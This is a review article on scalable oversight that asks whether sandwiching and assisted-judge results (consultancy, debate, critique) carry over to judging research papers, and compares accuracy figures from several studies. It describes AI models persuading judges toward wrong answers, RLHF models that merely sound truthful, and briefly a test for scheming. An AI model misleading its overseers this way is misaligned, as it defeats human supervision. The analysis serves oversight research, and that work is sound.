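# Do Sandwiching and Assisted-Judge Results Carry Over to Evaluating Research?

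## What is a sandwiching study, and what would it mean to run one on research?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. It arises from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions become the reward for further training. This works when the raters can tell true answers from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), expect that when raters cannot, RLHF will produce models that merely sound truthful.

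Remedies are hard to test when people can't tell whether the model's answer is right, because they then can't tell whether the remedy worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed testing them on tasks at which the model beats some people and loses to others. The weaker group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the stronger group, and the stronger group then checks the result. Cotra called the design "sandwiching" because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

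Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model had been trained on more medical research than any one clinician could read, along with much outdated research and social media chatter about health. The question was whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or opening a medical text. They might ask the same thing in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with sensible reasons. That could easily fail, since the model may repeat a popular myth as consistently as a fact, but clinicians can check afterwards how often it failed.

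### Roles, loops and relaxations

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill needed to do it reliably alone. The model has most or all of the knowledge and skill the task requires but does not reliably use it. The experts have all the necessary skills and make an honest effort, so their evaluation represents the best supervision anyone could offer.

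The description of the model distinguishes capability from alignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little extra training on good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but still performs poorly when simply asked. The non-experts therefore have to draw out an ability that the model already has.

A sandwiching study runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try one approach after another until they are convinced that the model performs satisfactorily. The experts join only then, to compare the result with how the model performs under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this process with new oversight strategies and ends with a judgment on whether any strategy of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is to find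 a technique that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because there will be no outer loop with a system that outperforms every expert.

This is also why the experts have to stay out until the end. The non-experts can't even use existing expert writing. Any such help would give them knowledge that future supervisors will lack.

Bowman and colleagues did not run the full design. They relaxed it in two ways:

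- **A fixed model.** Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or inspect its workings. Bowman and colleagues regard a success under this restriction as nearly as good as a success in the full design, since a person and a model who reliably reach right answers together could produce the data for retraining later.
- **Stored labels in place of experts.** The tasks were multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were already on file, so no expert had to attend. The cost is that nobody observes how well an expert would have done with the same model.

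Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question. They concede that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

Later experiments kept the stored labels but changed other parts of the setup. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster. An "assisted judge" is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, who decides with help from an AI whether an answer or a piece of work is right.

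For research, the stored labels matter most. They are an answer key that does not depend on the judges being tested. Multiple-choice questions already come with such a key.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

The form of the help varies between studies, as an invented example can show. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and wants to know whether she can safely take ibuprofen. The correct answer is no, because taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. The judge has no medical training.

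In **consultancy**, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol as a baseline for their debate experiments, and they assigned the model's answer at random. So half the time, the judge hears a fluent case for the ibuprofen: pharmacies sell it without a prescription, one tablet is a small dose, and millions of people take it. They meant this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF.

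In **open consultancy**, the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. A model with accurate knowledge of pharmacology will warn against the ibuprofen, and a judge who simply agrees will be right. The problem is that the model also argues for its answer when that answer is wrong. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people talked freely with a helpful assistant, a protocol that Kenton and colleagues liken to open consultancy.

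Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the name "open consultancy" to Fabien Roger, who in 2024 described a procedure in which the judge's confidence also serves as the model's training reward. Both they and Kenton and colleagues use the name whether or not the model is trained this way. The difference matters because a model that has practised convincing judges should be harder to see through than one that merely states its opinion. Roger thinks the training is essential if open consultancy is to be a strong baseline.

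In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before the judge decides. If one says a single ibuprofen tablet is harmless, the other can reply that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hampers clotting, which is dangerous for someone whose blood already clots slowly. The judge doesn't need to know any of this beforehand. The hope, as Michael and colleagues put it, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a model trained to win debates learns to avoid claims its opponent can refute. Kenton and colleagues add a variant, open debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it.

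**Critique** is a reduced form of debate. One model answers that the ibuprofen is safe, and a second model, or the same model in a second pass, looks for faults in that answer, such as its failure to mention bleeding. The critic does not have to defend the opposite view. In the more ambitious versions that Bowman and colleagues describe, people use a critic to help train the main model and train the critic in the same way.

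A judge could also ignore all the arguments and accept the model's answer every time. The resulting accuracy is the deference baseline. It is 50% in consultancy, because the model is randomly assigned a side to argue. In open consultancy it equals the model's own accuracy, which may be high. Recchia and colleagues therefore ask whether any given protocol outperforms simple deference.

### The share of the gap closed

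To compare studies, one needs a measure of how far assistance moved the non-experts towards the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a 2026 restatement of the sandwiching design, looks at the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. For judges with an accuracy score, the corresponding fraction is:

Share of the gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

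A value of 0 means the help made no difference, and 1 means the non-experts matched the experts. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, individual participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The share is therefore 18.2 ÷ 32.8, or about 55%.

That 90% is a guess at how a committee of experts would score, and the fraction of the gap closed is sensitive to it. If the experts had scored 80%, the same participants would have closed about 80% of the gap. The fraction also doesn't show whether participants exercised any judgement. Suppose people score 60% on their own, the model scores 85% on its own, and experts score 90%. A judge who always defers to the model closes 83% of the gap without evaluating anything. Studies should therefore report the share of the gap that deference alone would close alongside the share that participants closed.

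### A machine-learning paper in the same design

Suppose now that the thing to judge is a paper reporting that a new training method makes a language model more honest. Its evidence is that the model does better on a set of honesty tests after training than before. The paper is a research artifact, a term that also covers proposals, proofs and code with results. The non-expert might be a software engineer who can follow the argument but has never run this kind of experiment. The engineer gets help from an AI assistant, or from two AIs debating whether the paper's conclusion holds.

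In the ibuprofen example, any competent pharmacist can serve as the expert. Evaluating the paper requires knowledge of the training method, experience designing honesty tests, and the ability to spot a bad statistical comparison, which may have to come from different people. If so, the expert role goes to a panel, whose members may disagree.

A correct verdict is just as hard to define. The engineer could be trying to predict whether the claim is true, whether another team would get the same numbers, whether a conference would accept the paper, or whether it contains a serious flaw. The answers can differ, since a claim may be true even if the experiment behind it was careless, and careful work sometimes fails to replicate. Whoever runs the study has to choose one of these questions before scoring anyone, and that choice determines what "accuracy" means.

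Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could ask the model for a quotation from a story and look it up in the text. The engineer can similarly check parts of the paper by rerunning the code or recomputing an average. But an AI assistant working only from the finished paper cannot reveal whether the researchers ran the comparison twelve times and reported the best run. Rerunning the code also will not show whether a model that passes honesty tests would be honest in ordinary use.

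*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if nobody can write down the rule. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, with judges erring in the same direction.

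The honesty paper contains all of these. Its code is mostly crisp, but what its results imply about honesty is fuzzy and quite possibly hard to supervise. The parts are also hard to separate, because work that looks crisp involves many small decisions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) as "scheming_test.py". The code would run perfectly, but the file name would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, making the result worthless.

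Three differences therefore stand between the question-answering experiments and research:

- **No answer key.** Nobody has a file that records which papers are right, so a study must build a substitute out of expert opinion, replication or later events.
- **Many dependent steps.** The conclusion of a paper hangs on a chain of choices about data, measurement, comparison and interpretation. Some are load-bearing steps, whose failure would overturn the conclusion, and the judge does not know in advance which.
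- **Disputed criteria.** Competent reviewers can agree on every fact about a paper and still differ over whether it is important, or whether its evidence is enough.

A sandwiching study on research is still possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the missing answer key. One is to use tasks that specialists can supervise easily and non-specialists cannot, and to measure how much each protocol improves the non-specialists' supervision. This is Cotra's design applied to research. The other is to use finished research problems whose results came out after the model's training data ends. The first approach works only where specialists are reliable, so success there wouldn't show whether a protocol works on questions where specialists share the same mistake.

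### Why the answer matters

Few people can judge advanced research well, and they have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute lists "limited attention and throughput" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the same institute, expect AI agents to produce research faster than people do, which would pressure reviewers to hurry and lead them to miss more mistakes. If assisted non-experts could do part of the reviewing to an expert standard, senior researchers could spend their time on the cases that need them. Senior researchers' ratings are also a candidate reward for training AI systems to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and assisted non-experts could supply many more such ratings.

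So far this is only a possibility. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

How much to expect from a sandwiching study on research depends partly on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, and that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science owes its progress less to good judgement of single results than to repeated correction afterwards. For example, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous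 aether, a supposed medium for light waves, through much of the nineteenth century, until later experiments and theory dislodged it. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the record gives less reason than Carlsmith supposes to think that anyone, expert or not, can judge a new paper on the day it appears.

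## How close did assisted non-experts come to experts on question-answering tasks?

The question-answering experiments used questions with known answers, so nobody had to judge a new claim. On hard reading questions, assistance often closed most of the gap between non-experts' scores and experts' scores. But written arguments didn't help at all in two early experiments, and the gains were small or absent when weaker language models judged questions they lacked the skill to answer. The scores come from judges working with AI systems from 2022 to 2024, and current systems may be better both at explaining an answer and at defending a wrong one.

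### Exam questions, and stories read against the clock

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) draws mostly on practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals, in subjects such as law and sociology, where participants lacked specialised knowledge. QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!) tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Participants had only five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

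A data-labelling company recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and then a different 100 alone, without web search. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. People could clear the conversation if they suspected the assistant was sticking to an earlier mistake.

The researchers also tested the model alone. It did best when it reasoned through a question 20 times and answered from the attempt that a separate scoring model rated highest.

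| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Individuals with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90.0% (estimate) | 93.5% |

Assisted individuals closed about 63% of the gap between unaided people and experts on QuALITY (28.2 of 44.9 points) and 55% on MMLU. A judge who copied the model's best answers would have closed 41% on QuALITY and 26% on MMLU, so people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. With only 100 questions per condition, the averages could be off by several points. That matters more for the ten-point lead over the model than for the gains over unaided people, which were 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU.

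Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. The assisted group reached 86.0% on QuALITY, nine points above the average individual, and 78.0% on MMLU, less than three points above the average individual. Combining answers corrects mistakes that people make separately, so the MMLU participants may have been making the same mistakes. This could be because they all questioned the same assistant, but the sample is too small to tell.

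According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the assistant on facts and definitions and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and reset the assistant in between to see whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY they looked up paraphrases as well as quotations, since even a loose paraphrase often contained a distinctive word they could search for. The assistant was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

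The results are less certain than they look in the table. The averages leave out one person from each group, who scored 84% alone on MMLU and 89% alone on QuALITY, respectively. Both scores were higher than any of the model's. Bowman and colleagues removed these two because they hardly counted as non-experts, but acknowledge that removing strong participants makes it harder to notice when assistance fails to help. The removals also leave only four people per task. The person removed from the QuALITY group, a fast reader with five minutes, came within five points of the "experts", who were simply people with no time limit.

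Showing participants the correct answers as they went along seems to have had little effect, because accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the assisted task. The estimated expert score on MMLU is a bigger weakness than this feedback.

The confident errors are more worrying. With the assistant, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. The group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, 89 answers had that confidence, and 88% of them were right. The participants' confidence therefore didn't reveal these errors. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded plausible because they didn't know enough to object. The next section covers a later reanalysis of how much of the overall gain came from accepting the model's answers.

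### Arguments that did not help

Two experiments from earlier in 2022 had given people arguments on both sides of a QuALITY question, and neither found a benefit. The first was *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which 14 freelance writers argued for either a correct or an incorrect answer and supported it with up to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers, with the whole story on their screens, had only 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

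The workers rotated through three versions of the task. With the story alone, their accuracy was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the excerpts raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%, but showing the workers the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they distrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

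One possible reason was that the two arguments didn't respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 trial judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. Under a payment scheme that rewarded abstaining when unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Weak writing probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average.

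An example from the study suggests another explanation. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer was that it must deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same real line from the story, in which the ship says its "masters will be displeased with me if you arrive in a damaged condition". The rebuttal to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included a line in which the masters only wish to "question and examine" the captives. This is a good rebuttal, but a judge with the story on screen could search for "bounty" and find that out without a debate.

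Parrish and colleagues also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to argument. Both answers could be correct, with one only better or more complete, and the two sides' arguments were more evenly matched. The researchers suspected that such questions made debate especially difficult. Much of a research paper's discussion section raises questions of this kind.

### Debates over a hidden story

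Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the full story. Judges saw only the question, two answers, the debaters' arguments and whatever short excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. The stories were fiction, so general knowledge was almost useless. In 91% of the sessions, judges started with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer, and their accuracy without help would have been about 50%.

The debaters were people. Most came from New York University's debate team, and participants served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was:

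Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

Excluding the penalty, a judge who was 80% sure scored −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. The rule rewarded judges for stating their real confidence and gave low scores for confident mistakes.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable score at 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful recorded answers. Debate closed 80% of the gap between guessing and that score, and consultancy closed 56%. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story to the judges.

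When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. Judges therefore did well with GPT-4 as consultant in large part because the model argued badly, and there is little reason to expect them to do as well with a more capable model.

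Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate between AI systems. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. It generated 16 candidate arguments for each turn, and a second model selected the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the final test of 47 questions, judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. They received no feedback during the test, which removes one weakness of the experiments by Bowman and colleagues and Michael and colleagues. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect accuracy.

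How close debate-assisted judges came to experts depends on the expert accuracy one assumes, because Khan and colleagues never tested human experts on these questions. The judges were 88% accurate. Khan and colleagues compared this with 89%, a figure from QuALITY's creators for people who could read the story without a time limit. Using that figure, debate closed 97% of the gap. But the researchers had kept only questions that every such reader answered correctly, so they describe 89% as a lower bound. If experts would have scored 100%, the same judges closed 70% of the gap.

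Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better here than in the MMLU experiment. After debate, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but it would first have to check that the same level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on its own task. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

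In the tests by Khan and colleagues, judges' accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar trend when the debaters improve through training, which a later section examines.

### How verified quotations helped

In both experiments with hidden stories, software checked the debaters' quotations against the original text and showed the judge which ones matched exactly. Debaters therefore couldn't get invented dialogue marked as genuine, though they could still invent a character's motive.

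In the example of the alien ship, a debater for the wrong answer could have quoted the line about the displeased masters. There was no line about bounty hunters to quote, and an attentive judge could notice that. The mark doesn't show whether a quotation is in context or supports the conclusion, but an opponent can help show this by quoting the next sentence. In consultancy, the judge has to work out what the consultant has omitted. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

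Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote. It did best when it saw quotations without arguments, because any free text made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead it. This fits the finding that crowdworkers did better with excerpts alone than with excerpts and arguments. Much of the benefit of debate on these tasks may come from having someone find the right lines in a long text.

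But finding lines can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges were still less accurate with consultants than with debaters. An opposing debater seems to help judges interpret the quotations.

Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative story, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. A quotation checker would confirm that a research paper contains a sentence, but the sentence may still be wrong about the paper's subject. On a reading test, a confirmed quotation is stronger evidence, because the story is the only authority on what happens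 in it.

### Missing text and missing skill

Kenton and colleagues directly compared judges who haven't read a story with judges who can't follow a proof, using language models as the judges. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions, and the judge always chose between two answers.

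On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was alone. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better when it could read the article than it did with debate.

On five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge and the debaters had the same information. The weaker judges lacked skill or knowledge. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than without it (p = 0.037). For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. They conclude that debate offers a small advantage or none when the judge lacks skill.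 Extra rounds of debate did not help.

Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this is a low bar because the consultant so often has to defend a wrong answer. They also examined open consultancy, where the consultant preferred the right answer 84% of the time on the tasks without a hidden article. Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so they scored well on those questions and badly on the others. In open debate, judges caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

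These results don't show how people would have done as judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges' training prepared them to answer questions directly but gave them little practice at weighing a debate. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people outscored model judges under every protocol. Bowman and colleagues also found an 18-point gain on MMLU, one of the five tasks, for people who lacked the relevant knowledge. But their assistant was meant to help, whereas the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given. Neither experiment shows how debate would affect the accuracy of a person who has all the relevant text but can't understand it.

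### When searching the web is not enough

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) shows a large gap between experts and skilled non-experts. David Rein and colleagues built the benchmark from 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, though they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The paper also reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect.

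Anyone can close most of the gap on QuALITY by spending half an hour reading the story. On GPQA, capable non-experts had the web and as much time as they wanted, but still scored 31 to 40 points behind experts. A software engineer evaluating a machine-learning paper is in a similar position to the GPQA non-experts, able to look up every term and still miss that the paper's main comparison is invalid.

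These scores were measured without AI assistance, so they show how much room people have to improve but not how much assistance would help them. Experts also disagreed with the answer key on at least a quarter of the questions in their own fields, even though the questions were written to have one right answer.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

The judges in the hidden-story debates had no reason to care who was right. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, because strong opinions or confirmation bias might change the result. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who did have opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively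 than surgical masks.

The 121 claims came from a dataset whose creators had checked each one against scientific papers. Participants gave an initial verdict, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and gave a final verdict. The AI systems had reference sources and cited them in their arguments. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views is the difference between their final scores under the two protocols. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, from 64.2% to 71.1%, and the rest of the difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics improved under both protocols and ended 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The main text reports this difference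 as not significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

In the consultancy sessions, a single fluent advisor often changed people's minds. When a participant started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the participant ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions. When the participant was wrong and the consultant was right, 75% of participants switched, so people followed the consultant more often when it was right.

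Rahman and colleagues did not measure how experts would do on the same claims. If experts would have matched every answer on file, debate closed 19% of the gap, and more if they would have matched fewer. The 19% figure is far below the results on hidden stories, though people here started with better than chance accuracy. These claims were also controversial only among the public. The scientific literature had settled them well enough for the dataset's creators to label each one true or false, unlike the claims in a new paper that divides specialists.

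### The results side by side

The table gives gains in percentage points over the same kind of judge without assistance. For the hidden-story debates by Michael and colleagues, the baseline is the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The gains are not directly comparable across rows because the number of options, the time allowed and the quality of the expert figures all differ.

| Task and study | Judge | Check available | Gain | Distance from experts |
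|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions, Bowman and colleagues | Four people | Questioning and resetting the assistant | 18.2 | 14.6 below an estimate |
| QuALITY in five minutes, Bowman and colleagues | Four people | Searching the story | 28.2 | 16.7 below readers with no time limit |
| QuALITY in 90 seconds, one round of arguments, Parrish and colleagues | 194 crowdworkers | Story and excerpts | Loss of 1.6 to 4.6 from adding arguments | Not measured |
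| QuALITY in five minutes, with rebuttals, Parrish and colleagues | 16 people | Story and excerpts | Loss of 2.0 to 2.6, not significant | Not measured |
| Hidden story, human debaters, Michael and colleagues | People with debate practice | Verified quotations and an opponent | 34 | 8.5 below an estimated ceiling |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 debaters, Michael and colleagues | People with debate practice | Verified quotations and an opponent | 28 | 14.5 below an estimated ceiling |
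| Hidden story, GPT-4-Turbo debaters, Khan and colleagues | 21 people | Verified quotations and an opponent | 28 | 1 below a borrowed figure, 12 below a perfect score |
| Hidden article, Kenton and colleagues | Language models | Verified quotations and an opponent | Positive, except for the weakest judge | Below the same judge with the article |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, Kenton and colleagues | Language models weaker than the debaters | An opponent | Small or none; a loss for the weakest judge | Not measured |
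| COVID-19 claims, debate, Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with prior opinions | Cited sources and an opponent | 6.9 | Not measured; 29.9 below the answers on file |
| GPQA science questions, figures from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* | Skilled people from other fields | Web search | No AI assistance | 31 below, or 40 after adjustment |

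## Did assistance improve judgement, or did people defer to the model?

An assistant can raise a person's score by helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or by supplying answers that they accept because they have none of their own. The gain in accuracy looks the same either way. The difference matters when evaluating research, because a reviewer who accepts whatever the AI concludes passes on all of its mistakes.

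People simply deferring to the model could explain most or all of the best-known gain, which was on exam questions. When researchers later chose questions that people knew very little about, people working with an AI did slightly worse than the AI alone. The clearest improvements in judgement come from experiments with language models as judges, but even there the judge often seems to have deferred to a critic of the answer instead of to the answer itself.

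### Longer conversations went with lower accuracy

Bowman and colleagues thought their participants did well partly because they cross-examined the assistant. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of that experiment and of a replication with a stronger model, and counted the messages people sent before settling on an answer.

On the MMLU exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. People who reset the conversation were also less likely to be right. On the QuALITY reading questions, conversation length made no difference.

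People ask more about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong whatever they do, so this pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination made anyone worse. But it fits a simple strategy that Recchia and colleagues suggest may explain some of the gain, in which people answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's answer. Someone who does this can score higher than they would alone, and higher than the model, without assessing any arguments. The strategy would have been less useful on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the whole story.

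### What the rule alone would achieve

A rough calculation gives an idea of how far the rule could go. It is only an illustration, and Recchia and colleagues did not make it. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest:

Accuracy alone = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Participants scored 57.2% alone on MMLU, so *k* is about 43%. Now let them accept the model's answer wherever they would have guessed. If the model is right with probability *m*, then:

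Accuracy with the rule = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

The model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment happened to score 57.2% as well when it answered without reasoning first. The rule then gives 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%.

On QuALITY, people scored 48.6% alone, which implies that they knew 31% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model scored 59.2% when it answered directly. If people kept the answers they knew and took the model's answer for the rest, they would be expected to score 72.0%, but they scored 76.8% with the assistant. The other 4.8 points could come from checking the assistant's claims, since participants could search the story for them.

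Both results assume that the model is as accurate on the questions a person doesn't know as on the ones they do. That probably overestimates its accuracy on the questions they don't know, since obscure questions are likely to be hard for both. Suppose the MMLU model was right on 80% of the questions that people knew. To average 57.2% overall, it must have been right on only 40% of the others, and the rule would then give 66%. Something else, perhaps skilful questioning, would then have to explain more than nine points of the gain.

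The calculation could also underestimate the model. With its best method, the model scored 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY. If people could get answers that accurate from it in conversation, the rule would give 80.4% and 77.3%, both higher than they achieved. So the calculation can't establish that people on QuALITY checked anything. Their notes are better evidence that they did.

The arithmetic does show that the MMLU score can be reached without any skill at evaluation. The rule beats the model alone by *k* × (1 − *m*), which shrinks towards zero as *m* approaches 100%. The table gives this advantage in percentage points for illustrative model accuracies. The last row uses the non-experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored 34% with web access, which implies that they knew 12% of the answers.

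| Who uses the rule | Model 60% accurate | Model 75% accurate | Model 90% accurate | Model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU participants, who know 43% | 17.2 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| QuALITY participants, who know 31% | 12.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| GPQA non-experts, who know 12% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The right-hand columns are probably closer to the present. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists graduate-level science questions among the tasks at which leading models now succeed. A model that scored 90% on GPQA would also outscore the specialists, who scored at most 74%. A sandwiching study on those questions would then make little sense, because the experts too would do better by copying the model.

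A software engineer reviewing a machine-learning paper is probably closest to the situation in the GPQA row. If the engineer can answer only one question in eight from their own knowledge, the accuracy of their judgements depends almost entirely on whether they can tell when the AI is wrong.

### Seven minutes with a model that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues tested that ability directly. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, so anyone who always copied it would score 75%. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. They also received the questioning techniques that had seemed to help in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

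People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. This is a 16-point gain, but they would have scored four points higher by copying the model, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007). Reporting only the before-and-after figures would have hidden this shortfall.

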